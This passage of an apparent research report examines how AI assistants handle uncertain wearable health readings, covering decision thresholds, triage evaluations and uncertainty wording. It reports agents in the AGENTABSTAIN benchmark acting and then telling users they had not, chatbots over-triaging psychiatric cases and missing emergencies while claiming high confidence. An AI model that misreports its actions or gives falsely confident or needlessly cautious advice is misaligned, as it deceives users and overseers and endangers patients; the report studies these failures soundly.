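A further step is to do the calculation in code and give the model only the result to explain. For example, a program would combine the corrected reading of 44 with the illustrative prior used earlier (an average of 42 and an SD of 8) and return an estimate of 43, a 95% range of 34 to 53, and a 25% chance that the true value is below 40.

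| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Bare number | ChatGPT and Claude both took Fowler's VO2 max estimate as accurate |
| Verbal label | "High" and "low" labels had a small effect on search results; verbal levels of dependence made strong models less exact |
| Accuracy as a percentage | Little effect in two small models; almost exact use by Opus and Sol in abstract problems |
| Interval | Proposed; none of these experiments used one |
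| Interval with device, version and wear time | Proposed; the closest test is the provenance record of Huang and colleagues |
| Calculation in code, explained by the model | Tests of the calculation only, not of the explanation |

Robotics provides some evidence for using code. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a robot that searched a simulated home using a language model's information about where people usually keep things. The robot completed its tasks when a Bayesian program updated the likely locations, but failed in three of five trials when the language model updated them itself. Five trials are very few, but it makes sense for the model to supply general knowledge and the program to do the arithmetic. Jhang describes a similar design, LEAP, in which a model estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis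 and a fixed formula combines the estimates.

Even when code does the calculation, someone has to choose the prior, and the earlier VO2 max example showed that a poor choice can do as much damage as ignoring the watch's bias. If the model chooses it, the model's overconfidence can enter the calculation, so the tool should return the prior along with the result. Mistakes in the code are also hard to catch afterwards. Models repeated about a third of the wrong results that Yang and colleagues planted in a code tool.

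The explanation should also be checked, because a model could still turn "25%" into "your fitness is fine". A second model call may not be enough, since GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans when asked to judge them in a planning experiment that Samani and Atkeson review. A program can at least compare the numbers in the explanation with those in the tool's output.

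## From uncertain conclusions to advice

Even a perfect calculation gives the assistant only a probability, and the person usually wants advice. For the Apple Watch reading of 34 discussed earlier, the chance of low fitness (a VO2 max below 35) came out at 12%. The right advice depends on both the probability and how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so firm advice can make sense even when confidence is low. For example, people leave a house when they smell gas, even if they think a leak is unlikely.

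### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that action is needed, B the benefit of acting when it is needed, and C the cost of acting needlessly, both compared with doing nothing. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it beats doing nothing when:

pB > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, and so:

decision threshold = C / (B + C)

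The doctors Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of needless treatment. The two formulas are equivalent, with H in place of C.

If finding low fitness does nine times as much good as a needless treadmill test does harm, the threshold for suggesting the test is 1 / (9 + 1) = 10%, so a 12% chance of low fitness is enough. If a correct warning of poor fitness does as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for warning the wearer is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%, so 12% is far too low. The assistant can therefore suggest a test fairly firmly while still being very unsure about the wearer's fitness.

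The 12% estimate was uncertain, and its plausible range, 8% to 24%, includes the 10% threshold. Suggesting the test gains 0.2C on average if the true chance is 12%, loses 0.2C if it is 8%, and gains 1.4C if it is 24%. Within this range, not suggesting the test could therefore lose up to seven times as much as suggesting it.

B should count only the loss that treatment prevents. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example losses of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, not 95, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

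The downsides also differ between people, and Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this with a factor for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment. Someone who minds a treadmill test twice as much as assumed above has a threshold of 2 / (9 + 2) = 18%. Since 12% is below that, the assistant shouldn't push them towards the test. It can ask how they feel about a test before recommending it.

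Risk scores for future events need a different formula, because treatment prevents only some of the events. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the risk above which treatment is worthwhile by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents 80% of blood clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of people, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 2% / 0.8 = 2.5%.

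### When another measurement is worth having

An assistant can also suggest measuring again before anyone acts. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a rule for when to test, based on two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

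If the assistant would otherwise recommend action, a test that is always right avoids an average loss of (1 − p)C from acting needlessly. If the assistant would otherwise recommend doing nothing, the test gains pB on average. The test's value is the smaller of these two amounts, and it peaks at the decision threshold.

Alerts for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, are an example. Doctors often treat AF with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose, for illustration, that treating someone who has AF does four times as much good as treating someone without it does harm. Treatment is then justified when the chance of AF is above 20%. In a Japanese study of a home monitor, only 12.9% of the people who got an alert had confirmed AF, compared with 54% of those with a suspicious recording in a Dutch trial of the Apple Watch.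 Treatment without further checks would therefore be wrong after the Japanese alert and justified after the Dutch one, but a reliable check is worth about the same in both cases. After the Japanese alert, it would let doctors treat the 12.9% who have AF, an average benefit of 0.129 × 4 = 0.52 times the harm of needless treatment. After the Dutch one, it would spare the 46% who don't have AF from treatment, which is worth 0.46 × 1 = 0.46 times that harm. Reviewing a heart recording is almost certainly less of a burden than either.

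The measurement an assistant should suggest depends on the likely error. Tightening a loose strap can fix a failed recording, and repeating a reading reduces random error. If the likely error is a constant bias, the person needs a different method, such as a cuff for blood pressure or a treadmill test for fitness.

Simple checks can come before more demanding ones. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023) followed 86 people in Michigan who had reported an irregular-heartbeat alert. To check for atrial fibrillation (AF), they asked 74 of them for six short electrocardiograms (ECGs) from an Apple Watch over about three days, and 59 sent at least one. Only five of these people had recordings that showed AF or were unclear, and needed to wear a monitor for a week. The monitor confirmed AF in two of the three people whose watch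 recordings had shown it. Over the next three years, doctors diagnosed AF in only one more person from the group, whose watch recordings had been unclear. But AF comes and goes, so a normal ECG doesn't prove that an earlier alert was false.

### Large errors that do not matter, and normal readings that do not help

The Apple Watch's hypertension alert misses more than half of the people it is meant to find, but a 65-year-old who hasn't had a blood-pressure check in the past year is due a cuff reading with or without an alert. University of Utah Health cites guidelines that recommend a check every year from the age of 40.

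The same guidelines recommend checks only every three to five years for people under 40 without other risk factors, such as a healthy 25-year-old who had a normal check last year. An alert raises the chance of hypertension in this age group to nearly one in two, which is a good reason to bring the next check forward. So the alert's accuracy matters more for the younger person, even though the older one is more likely to be ill.

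The missed cases would matter for older people too if the lack of an alert led them to skip the cuff reading. The researchers who made these estimates warn of this, and in its summary of their work, the University of Pennsylvania also warns of false confidence. The researchers calculated probabilities and did not observe what people did, so their work doesn't show how often this happens.

Symptoms should sometimes override a normal reading. Apple says its watch cannot detect heart attacks (The Independent, *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*). If someone has crushing chest pain and the watch has sent no alert, the missing alert has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. If calling an ambulance in time does 200 times as much good as a needless call does harm, calling is justified once the chance of a heart attack exceeds about 0.5%. The assistant should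 tell the person to call, however good the rest of their data looks.

ChatGPT Health has failed in a similar situation. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the product a message from a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. It showed its crisis-line banner for all 16 versions that described only symptoms and history, but for none of the 16 that added normal test results. Normal blood tests can help to rule out a physical cause, but they are no evidence that the person is safe. The test results may not fully explain the missing banner, because it was also erratic in further tests, where it never appeared for 10 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts.

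### Three views on what an assistant should answer

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which questions an assistant should answer. One view is that it should decline to grade anyone's health from wearable data. No laboratory can check a grade like the F that ChatGPT gave Fowler, and such a grade doesn't tell the person what to do. Avenatti, a clinician quoted by the Texas hospital group Houston Methodist, argues more broadly that wearables cannot yet be used to diagnose disorders of heart rhythm or blood pressure.

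Others would let the assistant answer with qualifications. A 12% chance can justify a test without any diagnosis, as the threshold shows. If the assistant declines to discuss an alert that the watch has already sent, the person has to decide alone, often knowing less about the device's error rate than the assistant does.

An assistant can be more cautious by answering only narrower questions, such as whether a reading has changed, since a constant bias does not affect a trend. *Waking up to wearables* notes that many health trackers already show blood-pressure trends with disclaimers against diagnostic use. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* mentions summarizing test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit as uses for AI health tools, and contrasts these uses with ChatGPT Health's poor results in judging urgency.

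### What heart-rhythm alerts do to people

If false alarms do serious harm, the case for declining is much stronger. Heart-rhythm alerts provide the best evidence of whether they do, because researchers have followed people who received them.

In the Michigan study, 32 of the 76 people interviewed said the alert had made them anxious, 26 mildly and 6 moderately. The average score on an anxiety questionnaire was within the normal range. Of the 86 people, 71 had got their alert from a blood-pressure cuff, and only one was sure it had come from a watch alone. Being better than a watch at measuring blood pressure doesn't make a cuff reliable at detecting AF.

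Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, studied stroke survivors who wore a Samsung watch and an ECG patch for two weeks. Of the 15 people who got an alert, the patch showed no atrial fibrillation in 10. Compared with people who got no alert, these 10 rated their physical health 7.5 points lower by the end and were less confident about managing their symptoms. Their anxiety scores did not change significantly. Nearly all the decline in physical health occurred in the five people who had more than two false alerts.

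Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and Tran and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the groups. Some of the false alerts came from extra heartbeats, which people can feel, so the heartbeats themselves might have made some participants feel worse. Of the 35 false alerts, 19 came from a noisy signal during a normal rhythm. When the researchers ran an improved algorithm on the same recordings, the total fell to 6, which suggests that fixing the upstream model would help more than any explanation from the assistant.

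The Dutch trial, *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), supports the use of alerts. Its researchers randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over at raised risk of stroke to wear an Apple Watch for six months or receive usual care. Doctors found new AF in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the others. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, more than half of the cases in the watch group had no symptoms. False alarms did not lead to a surge in emergency department visits. In the watch group, 5.9% made such a visit, compared with 8.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

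But the trial was too small to show whether finding AF earlier prevents strokes. Trained nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and a cardiologist checked the suspicious ones, so the results don't show what would happen if people had only an assistant to ask.

Without such a team, people may delay acting on an alert or not act at all. The Japanese study, *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026), followed 3,820 people aged 60 or over who used a cuff with a built-in ECG twice a day for three months. The device sent at least one alert to 1,700 of them and advised them to see a doctor. Only 399 did so because of the alert. Among the 175 with a usable date, half waited at least four weeks.

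Since 87% of the people alerted had no confirmed AF, ignoring the alert was often harmless, but it was risky for the 220 who did have AF. Kakei and colleagues report that 105 of them still had no diagnosis after a year. That figure is a rough estimate, because 44 of the 220 never answered the final questionnaire and the researchers subtracted diagnoses from everyone who had received an alert, not just the 220. People without palpitations were about half as likely to see a doctor, although AF often causes no symptoms. An assistant could explain this to them and suggest an ECG, which would do more good than declining to discuss the alert.

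Alerts would also create work for clinics. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion smartwatches have optical pulse sensors, and warns that giving ECG monitoring to everyone who gets an alert would produce vast amounts of data to analyse. C therefore includes doctors' time, and a threshold that suits one worried person may be too low for a health service.

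### Missed emergencies

An assistant that judges urgency can also send home someone who should be in hospital. In the main part of their test, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. Its choice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). It was too urgent in 65% of the cases that needed no doctor, although it sent none of those to an emergency department.

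The 52% comes from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), each with and without measurements. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test, ChatGPT Health missed no strokes, severe allergic reactions or other textbook emergencies.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran one version of each case on six other models. Under the original instructions, which required a one-letter answer and banned questions, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses to emergency cases. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when the researchers kept the rewritten messages but required a one-letter answer.

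The free answers were less alarming than that 50% suggests. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the person to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges often scored this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the person still had to check or report. Good qualified answers often take this form, because the person then knows which measurement would change the advice. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample was small and nobody tested whether patients would follow such a plan.

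Other evaluations in 2026 produced lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, and *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered questions about breathing problems.

| Evaluation | Systems | Emergency or high-risk answers with too little urgency |
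|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% (33 of 64) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original instructions | Six models | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free answers | Six models | 50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% (23 of 415) |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% (8 of 50) |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 22% (11 of 50) |

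The cases differ too much to rank. In the psychiatric test, each message contained every fact needed for the decision, which real users' messages rarely do. When the chatbots were wrong, their advice was too urgent 97% of the time, and they correctly judged only 20% of the cases that needed care within a week. Constant over-caution is harmful if people learn to ignore the advice, as most did with the Japanese alerts.

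Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked the chatbots how confident they were. They answered "high" in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies. An assistant therefore can't rely on this kind of stated confidence to decide when to send someone to hospital. It needs a probability based on the evidence and a threshold that reflects the danger.

Adding measurements reduced false alarms in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health but didn't clearly help with emergencies. When given clinical findings such as blood tests and vital signs, it recommended overly urgent care in 34% of the mildest cases, compared with 95% without them. In emergencies, it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough 56% of the time with these findings and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In one asthma case, its response mentioned a warning sign in the blood gases but discounted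 it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The evidence supports declining to give an overall grade, since there is no reference to check a grade against and it leads to no particular action, but it doesn't support declining to discuss an alert or a symptom. An assistant that answered only questions about trends would avoid some errors from bias, but it would fail someone who asks about a falling blood-oxygen trend while struggling to breathe. Qualified advice fits these cases best, provided the assistant puts dangerous symptoms first and says which result would change its recommendation.

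### Whether agents know when not to act

Mistakes matter more when an assistant can act for the user, for example by cancelling an appointment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task, and in the other, the researchers changed one detail so that it should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

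The models responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Newer models have since replaced these, but skill at completing tasks did not predict restraint, so more capable models won't necessarily be more careful.

Agents did worst on conflicting evidence, getting an average of 28% of pairs right. In one example, a file's own data listed its version as 2024, but a registry listed it as 2025. An assistant faces a similar conflict when a watch and a laboratory disagree about someone's fitness. Among the problems that agents could discover only while working, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned information that should have stopped them. Similarly, as noted earlier, models' reasoning often contained doubts about a tool's output that the user never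 saw.

The threshold formula implies that an agent should need more certainty when a needless action would do more harm. The models showed no clear sign of doing so. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task would change something, such as by sending money, and in 61.8% of cases where it only called for a report. In 2.6% of all the cases where they should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they hadn't.

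These rates don't carry over directly to health data, because the tasks contained definite flaws, while a sensor's error is a matter of degree. They are still a good reason not to rely entirely on the model to hold back. A developer could write the threshold into the software and block any change to an appointment or a prescription until a person confirms it, but still let the assistant suggest a cuff reading.

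## How to put the uncertainty into words

An assistant that has worked out how far to trust a reading still has to tell the person, usually in a sentence or two. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the number itself and can be expressed as a range. If an Apple Watch Series 10 shows a VO2 max of 38, for example, the true value is probably between 32 and 56. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the number. That range comes from 35 mostly young, very fit volunteers, so it may not apply to a sedentary 60-year-old.

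Some numbers have uncertainty that an assistant can describe but not quantify. A readiness score, for example, has no reference measurement to compare it with, so an assistant can explain the score's weaknesses but would have to invent a "plus or minus 5".

Direct uncertainty can take many forms. Van der Bles and colleagues list nine, from the most precise to the least. Applied to the watch reading, they look like this:

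| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | A curve of how likely each VO2 max is |
| Summary of a distribution | "44 after correction, with a 95% range of 32 to 56" |
| Rounded number or range | "Somewhere from the low 30s to the mid 50s" |
| Predefined category | "Low confidence", on a scale that the app defines |
| Qualifying words | "Probably above 35" |
| List of possibilities | "You may be less fit, or the strap may have been loose" |
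| Mention that uncertainty exists | "This estimate could be wrong" |
| No mention | "Your VO2 max is 38" |
| Denial | "Your VO2 max is definitely 38" |

Uncertainty is easily lost when one group assesses the evidence and another reports it. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The Butler Review later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had dropped or blurred warnings about uncertainty that were in the original intelligence assessments. An assistant that reports data from a watch is in the same position as the dossier's writers, except that the data usually comes without warnings, so the assistant has to look them up.

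### Ranges, sentences and trust

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could be due to chance.

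In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics, first with 10,519 people in 12 countries and then with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiments | Perceived uncertainty, range | Perceived uncertainty, sentence | Trust in the number, range | Trust in the number, sentence |
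|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four of 2020, combined | +0.43 | +0.88 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| COVID-19, 12 countries | +0.13 | +0.28 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| COVID-19, United Kingdom | About 0 | +0.55 | +0.07 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the figures for perceived uncertainty cover only current deaths, while those for trust also include forecasts. The +0.07 could be due to chance. Trust in the people behind the numbers changed less than trust in the numbers. In the four combined experiments, trust in the people fell by 0.03 when the uncertainty was given as a range and by 0.21 when it was given as a sentence.

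Kerr and colleagues sensibly advise communicators to give a range where they can. But the last row suggests that one reason a range doesn't reduce trust may be that readers don't take in the uncertainty. They rated the uncertainty of an average of 555 deaths a day at 3.70 out of 7 when it came with a range of 439 to 698, and at 3.72 when it didn't.

Readers also struggle to judge how wide a range is. In the second experiment of *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, halving or doubling the unemployment range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers would probably also struggle to judge a VO2 max range of 32 to 56. Few people know that it covers both an unfit adult and a keen runner, so the assistant has to tell them.

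Adding a single word, such as "estimated" or "around", had even less effect and did not make people see a number as more uncertain. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. "An estimated 3.9%" had no clear effect, but "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" raised perceived uncertainty slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations, without reducing trust. An app that calls its VO2 max figure an "estimate" therefore probably doesn't make users see the figure as more uncertain.

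These studies mainly measured trust, but more trust isn't always better. A VO2 max reading that may be off by 12 units deserves less trust than most people would give it, so wording that leaves their trust unchanged has failed. The experiments also used public statistics rather than personal health data, and readers were never told that a number tends to be too high or too low. The effect of telling people that their watch usually reads low is still unknown.

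### Labels for weak evidence

Indirect uncertainty is harder to express as a number, so organisations often use a label such as "low quality". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. In the first of two experiments, with 949 people, the graphic described the evidence as either high or low in quality:

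| Average rating out of 7 | "Low" | "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.11 | 4.74 |
| How well eye protection works | 4.16 | 4.64 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.47 | 3.85 |

The effect on people's intention to wear eye protection appeared in only one of the two experiments. The answers of people who saw no label did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the label "high". An assistant that reports a VO2 max without comment may therefore leave the impression that good evidence supports it.

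Labeling evidence as low quality can also do harm. People who saw the evidence for eye protection labeled "low" rated the protection itself as less effective, though weak evidence doesn't mean that it doesn't work. An assistant that called a watch's hypertension alert "low-quality evidence" might talk someone out of the cuff reading they need. It would be safer to give the weakness and the recommended action together, for example, "The watch can't measure blood pressure, so check it with a cuff this week."

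### What people understand by "likely"

Chatbots mostly express probability in words, and even official definitions of those words differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as 66–100%, the European Food Safety Authority as 66–90% and NATO as 60–90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. American intelligence agencies define it as 55–80%. A 95% chance is therefore "likely" only under the IPCC's definition.

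In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the writer means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

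| Where readers could find the official numbers | Average overlap | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link opened it, and about as few reported using the pop-up box. If an assistant puts its error figures behind a "learn more" button, many users will probably miss them. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also notes that research consistently criticises the use of verbal terms alone, and that some people even put the terms in the wrong order.

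People interpreted "unlikely" less consistently than "likely". Negative wording can also change decisions. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain". Another group had given the two phrases the same probability.

Scales with a few named levels can also mislead, because people may assume that the steps between levels are equal. European avalanche services rate danger on five levels from low to very high, and the danger is meant to rise more steeply with each level. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 users of Scottish forecasts how likely a person crossing a steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each level. The average answers were 9%, 24%,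 46%, 66% and 84%, which are almost equal steps. Only 11% of users gave answers that rose more steeply with each level, and professional forecasters misread the scale too. Someone who sees "low", "medium" and "high" confidence in a health app may make the same assumption.

For the hypertension alert discussed earlier, these results support using a word followed by a number: "You probably have high blood pressure. About 70 in 100 people like you who get this alert have it." The number limits how differently readers can interpret "probably". Ebert and colleagues found that people's estimates depended on whether they answered in percentages or in frequencies such as "out of 100", so a developer should test both formats.

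### How people read a model's hedges

Language models often have information about their own reliability that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and judged how likely each was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

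Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' judgements were better calibrated and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

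However, participants did not answer more questions correctly. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most had no other source of knowledge about the subject. Someone with a doubtful watch reading can often take another measurement, so a hedge should be more useful to them if it comes with a way to check.

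Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. The longer explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 24 to 34 for the shorter ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations in general, not lists of caveats, but adding three paragraphs of careful qualification to a weak reading might still make it more convincing.

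The exact phrase matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began in different ways:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

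The percentages go up in steps of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, and the order of the middle rows may be partly chance. The top two rows show more clearly that people treated open doubt almost as an instruction to ignore the answer. That is too strong a reaction to a watch reading, which should usually get some weight.

Mild distrust can be useful, though. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

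Newer evidence suggests that models rarely offer such hedges unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models tended to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty, and a finding that they explain probabilities less often when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. So a person frightened by a heart alert may be less likely to hear how often such alerts are false.

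Other recent work studies how to display uncertainty as well as how to phrase it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) evaluates indicators of factual accuracy for chatbots, *U-Lens* (2026) helps users manage uncertainty in long answers, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) examines how the level of detail affects whether people check an answer.

### "I am unsure" and "the watch is imprecise"

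These two statements call for different responses. If the assistant doesn't know how to interpret a reading, a doctor may be able to help. If the watch is imprecise, a second opinion on the same reading won't help much, and the person needs a better measurement.

None of the experiments described here tested whether users notice the difference. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues leave open whether people react differently to uncertainty from difficult measurements and uncertainty from disagreement among experts. The comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but both of their phrases expressed doubt about the same answer without giving a reason. If impersonal doubt does have less effect, people may find "the watch is imprecise" easier to ignore than "I'm not sure", even when the statement about the watch is more accurate.

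Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people a VO2 max estimate of 38, attributing the doubt to the watch, the assistant, both or neither, and asking what they would do next. If people understood the difference between the two sources of doubt, those told that the watch was imprecise would choose a treadmill test more often than a second opinion.

Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, argue that people see text as subjective but sensor data as objective. When an assistant turns a fast pulse into "you are stressed", people may therefore trust its guess as if it were a measurement. Lee and Calvo call this an "illusion of objectivity" and advise against phrases such as "the sensor says". Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no user data to support it.

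One suggestion is to use more neutral wording, such as "heightened arousal detected", followed by a question about recent exercise. But a watch detects a pulse, and "arousal" is an interpretation that could itself worry someone. "Your pulse was higher than usual for an hour. Were you exercising?" is closer to the measurement, and the answer would show whether exercise explains it.

### The case for saying less

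In their 2020 paper, van der Bles and colleagues cite Osman and colleagues, who argue that the drive for transparency about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. They also cite work by Johnson and Slovic, in which some people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence and others saw it as a sign of the opposite. None of the 2020 or COVID-19 experiments found that stating uncertainty increased trust, so a company can't expect its users to trust it more for being candid.

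The measured losses from giving a range were small, however, and hiding the error has drawbacks too. Boxall, whose doubts about Google's health features came up earlier, showed his wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. This is one person's experience, but a clinician who can't tell a watch's accurate numbers from its poor ones has some reason to ignore them all.

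Another objection is that people ignore disclaimers. This is a good argument against generic disclaimers, many of which people probably should ignore, but it doesn't apply to a warning about a specific reading. A notice that a feature is for general wellness and not for diagnosis can appear under both an accurate resting heart rate and a VO2 max that is off by 12. Since it is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help the reader judge the accuracy of either. It also doesn't make the data easier to understand. In a British poll of 2,000 adults that Boxall cites, 60% had at some point looked at such data and not understood it.

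The most serious objection is that a caveat on every number would overload users and hide the caveats that matter. An assistant can leave out most caveats and include the uncertainty when it could change what the person does. If someone asks for last night's resting heart rate, "58" is a good answer because an error of a beat or two makes no difference. Lee and Calvo would also show less detail to users who seem anxious. Fewer figures may help, but the assistant should keep the one most relevant to the user's fear, such as how often an alert turns out to be false.

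The leading developers' written rules are similar. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said that models should express uncertainty when it would or should influence the user's behaviour, and more readily when the stakes are high. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also discouraged models from stating their certainty as a percentage unless the user asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and it counts needless caveats as a fault. Both companies revise these documents, so later wording may differ.

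OpenAI's text is more of a procedure, while Anthropic's describes a disposition and leaves more to the model's judgement. The ranking works better for facts than for measurements. If a watch shows 38, an assistant could take "Your VO2 max is 38" for a confident right answer, even though the true value may be six units away. The advice against percentages covers the model's own certainty, so an assistant can still give a range around a reading or a 70% chance after an alert.

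### One reading, four ways

Suppose someone with an Apple Watch Series 10 asks how fit they are. The watch shows a VO2 max of 38, and similar people average 42, the illustrative figure used earlier.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare | "Your VO2 max is 38, a little below average for people like you." |
| Generic disclaimer | "Your VO2 max is 38, a little below average for people like you. This is for general wellness only and is not medical advice." |
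| Over-hedged | "I'm not completely sure, but your VO2 max may be somewhere around 38. It could be higher or lower, and many factors can affect these estimates." |
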